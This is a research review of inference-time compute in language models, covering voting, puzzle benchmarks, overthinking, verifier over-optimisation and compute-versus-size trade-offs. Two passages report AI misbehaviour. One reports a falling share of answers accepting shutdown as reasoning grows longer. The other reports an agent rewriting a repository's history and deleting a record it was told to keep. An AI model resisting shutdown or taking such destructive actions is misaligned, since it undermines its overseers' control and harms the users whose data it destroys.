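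Instead of using a checker, the system sampled answers for each move until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single sample is right with probability q and all the wrong samples agree, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k). For q = 0.95 and 100 steps, a lead of k = 3 gives a 98.6% chance of getting the whole chain right and takes about 333 samples. Retrying the whole chain without checks until one attempt succeeds would take about 16,900 steps on average. For a million steps, k = 6 gives a 98% chance. The compute needed for s steps grows in proportion to s × ln s. It grows exponentially with the number of steps per model call, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

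Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, with k = 3. The system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers contained errors more often. The system completed all the moves correctly. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, so errors were not fully independent, and more correlated errors could defeat the method.

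The experiment also supplied a known strategy and a natural division into small steps, which most hard problems lack. It shows that the compute required can grow almost linearly when a problem is already divided into steps, but finding that division may be the hardest part.

The main system in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* is a tiny network of 800,000 parameters that solves Sudoku by crossing out candidate digits, guessing when it gets stuck, and restarting when it detects a contradiction. About 1.8% of the digits it crosses out are correct ones, partly because some searches are already on a wrong path. It still solves 99.9% of very hard puzzles, because it runs 64 searches at once and can restart any of them. Without the part that detects contradictions, it solved 27%, and every failure was a wrong answer. Detecting contradictions and restarting therefore makes wrong eliminations during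 the search much less harmful.

### Which limits have moved in 2026

Some tasks that used to cause a collapse no longer do. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on Blocks World. The models list the blocks above each target block and clear the stacks one by one, splitting a large problem into several small ones. Their performance stayed high even when the researchers disguised the puzzle as an abstract graph problem.

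In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 was almost always right on tasks such as finding the majority in a list, and its reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the length of the input. With reasoning turned off, accuracy fell to chance. The paper's theory predicts that the tokens for these tasks must grow at least linearly. Linear growth is close to the best case in the step-success model. For easier tasks, such as finding the largest number, token use often levelled off.

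Logic puzzles are still difficult. A logic-grid puzzle gives clues for working out, for example, which of five neighbours owns the zebra. With five houses and five attributes, there are 120⁵, or about 25 billion, possible arrangements. On ZebraLogic, a 2025 benchmark of such puzzles, accuracy falls as the number of constraints increases, which its creators call the curse of complexity. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. The fourth column shows the average tokens per attempt divided by the success rate.

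| Level | GPT-5 solved | GPT-5 tokens per attempt | GPT-5 tokens per solved puzzle | Kimi K2 solved | Kimi K2 tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,154 | 5,000 | 77.1% | 10,602 |
| Human easy | 69.5% | 10,180 | 14,600 | 56.2% | 29,714 |
| Human normal | 58.1% | 17,274 | 29,700 | 41.0% | 43,751 |
| Human hard | 5.7% | 19,862 | 348,000 | 1.0% | 61,307 |

GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens per attempt at the hard level as at the trivial level, but about 70 times as many per solved puzzle. A budget based only on the length of each answer would miss most of the increase. Unlike in the Apple study, token use did not fall at the hardest level. Berdoz and colleagues also split the models' reasoning into separate claims and found that re-checking made up a larger share of longer reasoning.

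Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles with adjustable difficulty. Accuracy often fell by more than half once difficulty passed a threshold, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They argue that true algorithmic reasoning should degrade gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests pattern matching. The Tower of Hanoi table above weakens that argument, because a constant error rate per move is enough to produce an abrupt drop.

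One of their puzzles is Boolean satisfiability, which asks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Many computer scientists believed that its standard form, 3-SAT, takes exponential time in the worst case, an assumption known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) describes how AI systems refuted it that month. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, so nobody knows whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm. Neither the refutation nor the open question changes the measurements here, because the models reason in text and do not run the best known algorithm.

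The clearest recent progress is on very hard Sudoku and on finding the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. According to *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles of either kind in April 2026. In October, newer models tried 50 of each:

| Model | Sudoku solved | Tokens per Sudoku | Price per Sudoku | Price per solved Sudoku | Mazes solved | Price per maze |
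|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | $1.02 | $1.89 | 26% | $0.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | $1.42 | $2.09 | 26% | $0.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | $0.19 | $0.43 | 12% | $0.12 |

GPT-6 Astra solved the most Sudokus, but GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a fifth as much per solved puzzle. The models may be more capable than their October scores suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the limit of 100,000 output tokens on 14 of the 50 Sudokus, and many maze answers failed because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. On a smaller, hexagonal version of Sudoku, the same models solved 96% to 100% of the puzzles with only 2,300 to 3,800 tokens each.

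A model can score much higher while the cost of each success falls only slightly. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a test of 300 logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning turned on solved 6.0% at $0.78 per attempt. Its successor, Opus 4.6, solved 27.3% at $3.18 per attempt. The cost per solved puzzle fell from $13.00 to $11.65, so most of the improvement came from spending more on each attempt.

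### Do reasoning tokens follow human difficulty?

Human solving times could help predict costs if models reason longer on problems that take people more effort, and some evidence suggests that they do. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that both human response times and models' reasoning tokens increased with the difficulty of content moderation dilemmas. In the puzzles of Berdoz and colleagues, token use also rose at each level from "human easy" to "human hard".

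Models do not always use more reasoning tokens on problems that take people longer. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared human response times with reasoning tokens on 50 items involving invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini used more tokens on items that took people longer, but the results across models did not support a general link. One reason may be that invented words have little to do with solving problems step by step.

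A problem's familiarity may affect compute use more than its difficulty does. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Palod and colleagues that the length of the reasoning often depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data. A long but familiar puzzle could therefore need less compute than a short, unusual one. Familiarity could also help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi but not 11 moves of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than a few pairs are rarer on the web.

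Newer models differ in how closely their token use follows difficulty. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the tasks that websites use to tell people from bots. The researchers ranked the tasks by how often the models failed them, then divided each model's average number of thinking tokens on the hardest quarter by its average on the easiest quarter. Stronger models had higher ratios, while weaker ones used almost as many tokens on easy tasks as on hard ones. The total amount of thinking did not separate strong models from weak ones, and raising the effort setting improved only some of the four models on which it was tested.

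## When does more computation make answers worse?

Extra reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one, but more often it uses more compute without changing the answer. "Overthinking", or reasoning past the point where it helps, covers both cases. The harm is clearest when a question contains misleading details or when researchers prevent a model from stopping. Searching over more candidates can also make answers worse, because a flawed verifier has more chances to select a wrong one.

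### Telling waste from harm

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the first point at which a model could have answered correctly. They split each finished chain of thought into steps at the line breaks, and after every step they appended a fixed phrase that made the model answer at once. Let A(i) be the answer after i steps, y the right answer and N the total number of steps. The first sufficient point, τ, is the smallest i for which A(i) = y. Overthinking after τ is "verbose" if A(N) = y, because the extra steps only use more compute, and "harmful" if A(N) ≠ y.

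In one example, a model had to work out which species would decline if gulls disappeared. It first answered krill, which was right, then changed its answer to herring, even though it had concluded that herring would increase.

Most of the study used models that reason about images, but it also tested two models on text-only questions from GPQA and AIME 2025:

| Model | Questions | No reasoning | Normal length | Stopped at first right answer | Right answer lost |
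|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| Intern-S1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Intern-S1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Reasoning at normal length beat no reasoning in every row, and the gain was large. The last two columns probably overstate the harm from overthinking. Stopping at the first right answer requires knowing the right answer, and the test checks for it after every step. Qwen3 averaged 372.5 steps on AIME, which gave it many chances to hit the right answer by luck. Lucky guesses are even easier on GPQA, which is multiple choice. Caldarella and colleagues report some evidence against this explanation. On the image questions, harmful overthinking was more common when the model had to write its own answer (24%) than when it chose from a list (11%), and lucky guesses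 would produce the opposite pattern. Shortening the chains did not reduce the harm either.

Another model classified 4,842 harmful chains from the image tests by cause. Arithmetic slips were not the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. The models mostly misread the image on a second look or changed their answers without a good reason.

Reasoning that is unnecessary but harmless is easier to measure than reasoning that makes answers worse. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 1,880 chains of thought that ended in correct answers, written by four reasoning models for problems from GSM8K and MATH. If a model can already answer correctly after the first k of a chain's N steps, the chain's redundancy is 1 − k/N. QwQ-32B, for example, wrote an average of 23 steps on GSM8K problems and needed 1.2. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across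 the models and benchmarks, and from 46% to 85% on the hardest MATH problems.

Some of those steps did contain useful content. When a different model, GPT-4o mini, had to answer from the same partial chains, redundancy was only 31% to 60%. A reasoning model that can answer after one step may be able to solve the problem without writing much down, and the unfinished text may not contain the solution.

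The waste is clearest on trivial problems. Hu and colleagues cite *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times more text than ordinary models on such problems, for a marginal gain in accuracy. The pattern has continued into 2026, when Sun, Kwon and colleagues found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that the highest effort setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every setting.

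Zhai and colleagues trace this to training, where developers usually reward a model for a right answer whatever its length, so length alone does not lower the reward. They prove that no finite expected stopping time is optimal under such a reward. This explains wasted computation better than it explains worse answers, because the reward does fall when an extra step turns a right answer into a wrong one.

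### Preventing a model from stopping

A reasoning model writes a special marker when it finishes thinking. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) replaced that marker with the word "Wait" and let the model continue, several times per question. They tested this on GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2024 with three small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

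On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% as thinking grew to 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and datasets. It declined again in a second experiment, in which the models had to use exact budgets of up to 16,384 thinking tokens.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the curve by the spread of a model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers lie along a line, the model's answers are centred a distance D from the best one, and the reward falls off around the best one in a bell curve. If S is the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve, the expected reward is

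e^(−D²/(2S)) / √(2πS)

If a model's answers are normally distributed with variance S around a mean that is a distance D from the right answer, the probability density at the right answer is largest when S = D². With D = 2, the density rises from 0.054 at S = 1 to 0.121 at S = 4, then falls to 0.088 at S = 16. A little more randomness can therefore help a model that tends towards a wrong answer, because more of its answers land near the right one, but too much spreads them too widely. If D = 0, any extra randomness lowers the density at the right answer.

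In the smallest model, answers became more varied with each added "Wait". That fits the explanation but does not prove it, since a model whose reasoning was getting worse from some other cause would also give more varied answers. Splitting the same token budget among several independent chains and taking a majority vote gave up to about 20% higher accuracy than one long chain.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, ran a finer version of the experiment with two 32-billion-parameter models, R1-32B and s1-32B. They raised the budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500, adding "Wait" when a model tried to stop early and cutting it off when the budget ran out. The accuracy on 60 AIME problems was:

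| Thinking tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The decline at the end is much smaller than the gain before it. R1-32B's 0.9-point drop on 60 problems is about half a problem.

Accuracy peaked at fewer tokens on easier problems. On MATH, which has five difficulty levels, it peaked at about 1,500 tokens on the two easiest levels and at about 8,000 on the hardest. Zhou and colleagues also tracked "flips", or changes in a model's answer from one token budget to the next. Changes from right to wrong began to outnumber changes from wrong to right at about 2,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 8,000 on the hardest.

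The researchers read 80 of the AIME cases in which the model's answer went from right to wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer of 220 at 4,000 tokens, then decided it had probably overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a second method and made a mistake in it. In the remaining 10, the text had degraded.

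The published flip counts for AIME are inconsistent, however. Each count is meant to cover changes between a given budget and 16,000 tokens, so the count at 16,000 should be zero, but the paper lists 83 right-to-wrong flips. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, it lists 61 right answers lost and 43 gained, although accuracy rose slightly over that range. The accuracy figures are more reliable and show a shallow decline.

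### Distractors, false patterns and lost constraints

On some tasks, it takes much less computation to make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed questions on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In the "controlled" setup, they requested a certain amount of reasoning through the prompt or an effort setting. In the "natural" setup, they let the model decide how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest.

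One task asks how many items someone has, for example an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the question also contains distractors, which are irrelevant probabilities or snippets of Python code. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the questions with probabilities, and to about 80% on those with code. When models chose how long to reason, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors. In their chains of thought, models tried to use every detail in the question. They sometimes reached the simple answer and then returned to the distractors.

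OpenAI's o3 resisted these distractors better but had trouble with questions that resembled well-known puzzles. One question imitates the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate here, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

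In another task, models predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours are the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predict little. Results varied across models, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning. Showing the models a few students with their actual grades largely fixed the problem.

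The last main task is a set of logic-grid puzzles like the zebra puzzles in the previous section. In the natural setting, longer answers were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the shortest answers, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tested one arrangement after another and kept revisiting earlier deductions. Requesting longer answers had a less consistent effect. As the requested length increased, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered.

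Longer reasoning can also change answers that aren't scored for accuracy. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that expressed acceptance of being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

Gema and colleagues did not find inverse scaling on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant sentences added. Ghosal and colleagues did see accuracy decline on GSM8K, but they used much smaller models and forced them to write up to 40 times their usual amount. Longer reasoning therefore seems to lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic only when the model is weak or the length is extreme.

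### Forced length and chosen length

Adding "Wait" lengthens an answer, but it also makes a model continue after it has finished, a situation its training may never have covered. Any resulting drop in accuracy may therefore not apply to a model that stops on its own. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) supports this concern, reporting that accuracy first rises with forced length, but models then become unstable and repeat themselves.

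Zhou and colleagues tried to answer the objection by examining 312 long chains that R1-32B had written without forcing. Accuracy fell from 54.2% for chains of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000, close to the figures for forced chains. But models tend to write more on harder problems, so longer chains would be less accurate even if length did no harm.

The natural setting of Gema and colleagues is a better test because it compares answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. Accuracy declined there too, and on the logic puzzles it did so more consistently than in the controlled setting. Even so, the extra length may be a symptom of a bad start, since a chain that starts badly may run longer as the model keeps finding contradictions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which wrong answers used 225%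 more tokens than right ones and switched between ideas 418% more often. Wang and colleagues call this "underthinking" because the models abandon promising ideas too early.

Caldarella and colleagues avoid part of this problem by following a single chain, which the model wrote at its own length. When the model can answer correctly after 30 steps but not after 300, the question's difficulty cannot explain the change. Their evidence, together with the flips that Zhou and colleagues examined, suggests that models do lose right answers by continuing. How often this happens is less certain, for the reasons given above.

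Forcing a model to continue can also help. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025), which introduced s1-32B, found significant gains from adding "Wait". In their own results and those of Zhou and colleagues, more thinking also raised accuracy over a long stretch. *Thinking Long, but Short* proposes a method for keeping long sequential reasoning stable, so some of the decline in accuracy may come from how researchers extend the chain.

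These results are consistent with each other if each extra step can either catch an error or introduce one. Early on, many errors remain to be fixed, but later the answer is usually already right, so further steps mostly risk making it wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes a similar explanation to Wu and colleagues (2026), who found that the error rate per step depends on the difficulty of the sub-task and that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable.

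### When a search finds the verifier's mistakes

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating longer chains, repeated sampling and search as interchangeable, partly because they fail in different ways. Extra samples don't change a correct answer that the model has already written, but they can stop the system from returning it. This happens under majority voting when a wrong answer is the most common one, and under best-of-N when a wrong answer gets the highest score.

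Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right. A verifier scores most of the wrong answers below every right one, but one answer in 500 is wrong and scores above every right one. If the system samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score, it returns a right answer when the sample includes at least one right answer and none of the misleading ones. The probability of this is 0.998^N − 0.798^N.

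| Samples | At least one right | Returned answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 88% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 100% | 82% |
| 400 | 100% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 14% |

Accuracy peaks at about 21 samples. By then the model has almost certainly found a right answer, so extra samples only add chances to draw a wrong one that the verifier scores highly. In what researchers call over-optimisation, the search keeps raising the verifier's score after the score has stopped tracking correctness. A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers, like the one in the earlier example, does not cause this decline.

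Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Others, including Brown and colleagues on MATH, have seen accuracy level off instead. The outcome depends on how often the model writes wrong answers that the verifier scores highly.

Tree search uses its verifier more often, so it has more opportunities for the same mistake. In Cinquin and colleagues' greedy search, choosing among more next steps did not improve accuracy.

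### Do the strongest models of 2026 still overthink?

On average, more reasoning still helps the newest models, or at least does them little harm. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this on questions that are easy for people, where overthinking should be most likely. The benchmark has 136 groups of four similar questions. Its main score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on all four attempts, so one mistake in 16 answers counts as a failure.

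Eighteen of 21 models scored better at the highest effort tested than at low effort. The other three lost between 1.0 and 2.5 points, well within the margin of error. The table shows those three and three of the 18 that improved.

| Model | Score, low effort | Score, top effort | Thinking tokens, low | Thinking tokens, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% | 92.4% | 14 | 204 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% | 67.6% | 32 | 6,340 |
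| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1% | 63.0% | 252 | 5,162 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% | 85.8% | 787 | 9,852 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 70.2% | 68.9% | 601 | 13,775 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 43.6% | 1,219 | 2,834 |

Gemini 4 Neon used more than 12 times as many thinking tokens for no gain, which wasted computation but did no measurable harm. The averages may hide some harm on images. Gemini 4 Hydrogen rose from 85.5% to 93.3% on mathematics and algorithms but fell from 62.1% to 47.9% on vision, though the vision score comes from only 51 groups. Very long reasoning also caused Claude Haiku 5.5 to reach its output limit before answering in 2.0% of its attempts.

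Harder tasks show a similar pattern, with more exceptions. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on large data-analysis jobs, Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from 32.6 at low effort to 59.5 at extra-high, and the GPT-6 models also improved at every step, but Gemini 3.8 Flash slipped from 26.9 at medium to 26.2 at high. The Claude 5.5 models also gained steeply from more reasoning on the scientific tasks in *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), while several other models did not. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested slightly older models on interpreting words whose meaning depends on who is speaking or where, and found three declines. Accuracy fell for Gemini 3 Flash when effort rose from medium to high, for Gemini 3 Pro from low to high, and for Claude Opus 4.6 at the step up to max.

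Under a time limit, extra reasoning can also hurt results by taking time away from experiments. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gave agents 25 minutes to find faults in neural networks. On nine problems, Gemini 4 Neon scored 37% at medium effort and 25% at its highest setting. On all 42 problems, it scored 37% and 28%, and the highest setting fully solved slightly more problems. Effort had no consistent effect across the seven models, and two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 with identical settings differed by more than any two of its effort levels did.

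Sun and colleagues compared results on individual tasks instead of averages, using models from mid-2026. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line jobs, each of their eight models failed some tasks at its highest effort that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight tasks and gained five when it moved from high to extra-high effort. Some failures have a clear cause. In one task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a code repository's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep, while its lower-effort run passed. But the researchers ran each task only once per setting, and when they repeated a similar test four times, such losses occurred at about the rate expected by chance. When a higher setting fails where a lower one succeeded, a user therefore cannot tell whether the extra reasoning caused the failure.

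None of these 2026 studies repeats the distractor questions of Gema and colleagues, so it is unclear how much that weakness has faded. Kelly and colleagues found a related weakness in 8% of the wrong answers on their easy questions, where models accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle that had a key detail changed.

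## Is it cheaper to compute more or to use a larger model?

A small model with extra inference-time compute can match a much larger one, mainly on problems the small model already solves some of the time. On harder problems, and in services that answer billions of questions, the larger model is usually cheaper. A larger model has a higher one-time training cost and a higher cost for every token it reads or writes.

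### A break-even calculation

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and processing a token with the finished model takes about 2N. If a developer trains a model with ten times as many parameters on the same text, both training and processing each token take about ten times as many operations.

Someone who rents the models pays only for tokens. Suppose the small model costs $1 per million output tokens, the large one costs $10, and an answer takes 1,000 tokens. One answer from the large model costs a cent, which would buy ten answers from the small model. If the large model is right 80% of the time and a program can check the answers, the small model needs a success rate of 15% per attempt to match it, because 1 − 0.85¹⁰ is about 80%. On a real benchmark, the average would have to be higher because some problems have a success rate near zero. Without a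 dependable checker, the average would have to be higher still.

A developer also has to pay for training. Suppose training costs $10 million for the small model and $100 million for the large one, and the small model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. If its tokens cost a tenth as much, each question costs 3 cents with the small model and 1 cent with the large one.

| Questions answered | Total cost, small model | Total cost, large model |
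|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $13 million | $101 million |
| 1 billion | $40 million | $110 million |
| 4.5 billion | $145 million | $145 million |
| 100 billion | $3,010 million | $1,100 million |

Zhao and Ren calculate the break-even point by dividing the larger model's extra training cost by the amount it saves on each question. Here that is $90 million divided by 2 cents, or 4.5 billion questions. A service with 300 million questions a day would reach it in 15 days, and one with a million a day would need about 12 years. If the small model needed fewer than ten times as many tokens as the large one, it would be cheaper at any volume.

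Large services are far past this kind of threshold. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) considers 300 million users who each ask one 1,000-token question a day. They would use about 110 trillion tokens a year, and answering their questions would take about ten times as much compute as training a model the size of GPT-3.

### Early estimates of the exchange rate

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made the first careful measurement of the trade-off between training compute and search, using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and uses tree search to choose its moves. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed to play at the same strength by a factor of about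 15, down to a minimum of one position.

Jones had thought compute during play was much cheaper than compute in training, and so was surprised that one could easily substitute for the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play across every position the program might meet.

Epoch AI repeated and extended the Hex experiments and found that the rate at which search compute can replace training compute depends on how strong the player already is. For weak players, cutting training by a factor of ten took about 40 times more search. For strong players, about 13 times more search could replace 40 times more training. Near perfect play, the two could no longer be traded for each other.

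Epoch AI estimated that, for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times more inference compute could replace about ten times more training. Where answers are easy to check, as with code and formal proofs, it estimated that 100,000 to a million times more inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training, but it had low confidence in this estimate, which extrapolates far beyond the data. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* summarises the early work as showing that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the main stage of training on general text.

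*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* measures a method's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise a model's score as much as the method does. For example, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than moving to 540 billion parameters did. All the PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text, so the gain was at least 540/62, or about 9, for up to ten times the inference compute. Using a verifier to choose among 100 answers had a gain above 26 on a mathematics benchmark, for about 200 times the inference compute.

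The paper found too little data to estimate a gain for Tree of Thoughts. The measure requires scores from unaided models of different sizes on the same task, but Yao and colleagues had mostly tested GPT-4 on tasks they had chosen themselves. The published gains also apply only to particular benchmarks, whereas more training tends to help across many tasks.

### Fitting the method to the question

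The best-known study of the trade-off between inference compute and model size in language models is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). Snell, Lee and colleagues used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 test problems from MATH, and first asked how best to allocate a given amount of inference compute.

One way was to search against a process reward model. The step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected worked poorly, perhaps because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions and PaLM 2 writes differently. Snell and colleagues instead had the model finish each partial solution many times and used its success rate from that point as the label. They then compared three methods with budgets of up to 256 answers:

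- Best-of-N, which here added up the scores of all samples with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total.
- Beam search, with the process reward model scoring each step.
- Lookahead search, a beam search that wrote up to three further steps before scoring each candidate.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often did worse at large ones. Lookahead search generally did worse than both for the same compute. The likely reason is the over-optimisation described in the previous section. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long, because the verifier scored such outputs highly.

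The second way was to train the model to revise its own work. Asking a model to correct itself tends not to help on reasoning problems, so the researchers built training examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. They favoured wrong answers whose text resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to correct mistakes instead of starting again. The model's accuracy rose with each revision, even beyond the four it had seen in training. But about 38% of right answers became wrong at the next revision, so the system used a vote or a verifier to choose from the whole sequence. With this selection step, a sequence of revisions was slightly more accurate than the same number of independent answers.

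How well search and revision worked depended on the difficulty of the question. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to every question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model was right. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group. With revision, accuracy on easy questions was highest when the whole budget went into one sequence of revisions, while harder questions needed a mixture of separate attempts and revisions.

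The researchers then used half the questions to choose the best setting for each group and the other half to test those settings. With search, 16 answers nearly matched best-of-N with 64. With revision, 64 answers beat best-of-N with 256. The paper's abstract puts this gain at more than four times, its detailed results at "up to" four times, and its closing discussion at two to four times.

Even that saving leaves out the compute used to estimate how hard each question is. The 2,048 samples used for this are eight times the largest budget in the experiment. Grouping the questions by the verifier's scores worked almost as well as using the known answers, but it needed the same samples. The fourfold gain is therefore closer to an upper limit on what adapting to difficulty could save in this setting, and later schemes try to estimate difficulty with less compute.

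### Against a model 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues next compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and had trained on the same amount of text. The larger model answered each question once. To keep total compute equal, the small model could spend everything it had saved, in training as well as in use. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one can use

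M + 3(M − 1)/R

times the compute of a single answer, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. The first term is the saving per token. The second is the saving in training, spread over all the answers, so it shrinks as use grows. For M = 14, the three values of R in the study give these budgets:

| R | Situation | Compute allowed per question |
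|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Little use after training | 258 times a single answer |
| 0.79 | Use and training about equal | 63 times |
| 22 | Heavy use | 16 times |

On easy and medium questions, the small model generally did better when R was below 1, and on the easiest it could do better even under heavy use. On hard questions, or when R was large, the larger model was often the better choice. Extra samples help little when the small model almost never finds the right approach, and heavy use spreads the larger model's training compute over many queries. Epoch AI's example of 300 million users would reach an R of about 31 in one year, so a popular chatbot falls in the range where the larger model often did better.

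The comparison also favours the small model because the budget is measured in generated answers, which leaves out the verifier's compute. The small model was specially trained to revise its answers, while the larger one got no extra samples and no verifier. A developer who runs many queries might do best with the larger model and a few samples, though the study did not test this combination.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of a simplified model. In that model, drawing more candidates helps more than adding training data when the scores are good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

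### Later tests with open models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, repeated the experiment with open models and larger differences in size. For each small model, they looked for the best pairing of a process reward model with a sampling or search method. The larger models in the table wrote one chain of thought per question.

| Model | Method | MATH | AIME 2024 |
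|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | One chain | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Sampling or search, budget 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Sampling or search | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | One chain | 76.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Search with a 72-billion verifier | 91.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | One chain | 92.4% | 63.3% |

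With extra compute, the 1-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter model on MATH but not on the harder AIME problems. The 3-billion model beat it on both, though by only two problems out of 30 on AIME. Larger models gained less from the extra compute, which raised the 1-billion Llama model from 26.0% to 66.2% on MATH but a 72-billion Qwen model only from 83.8% to 91.8%.

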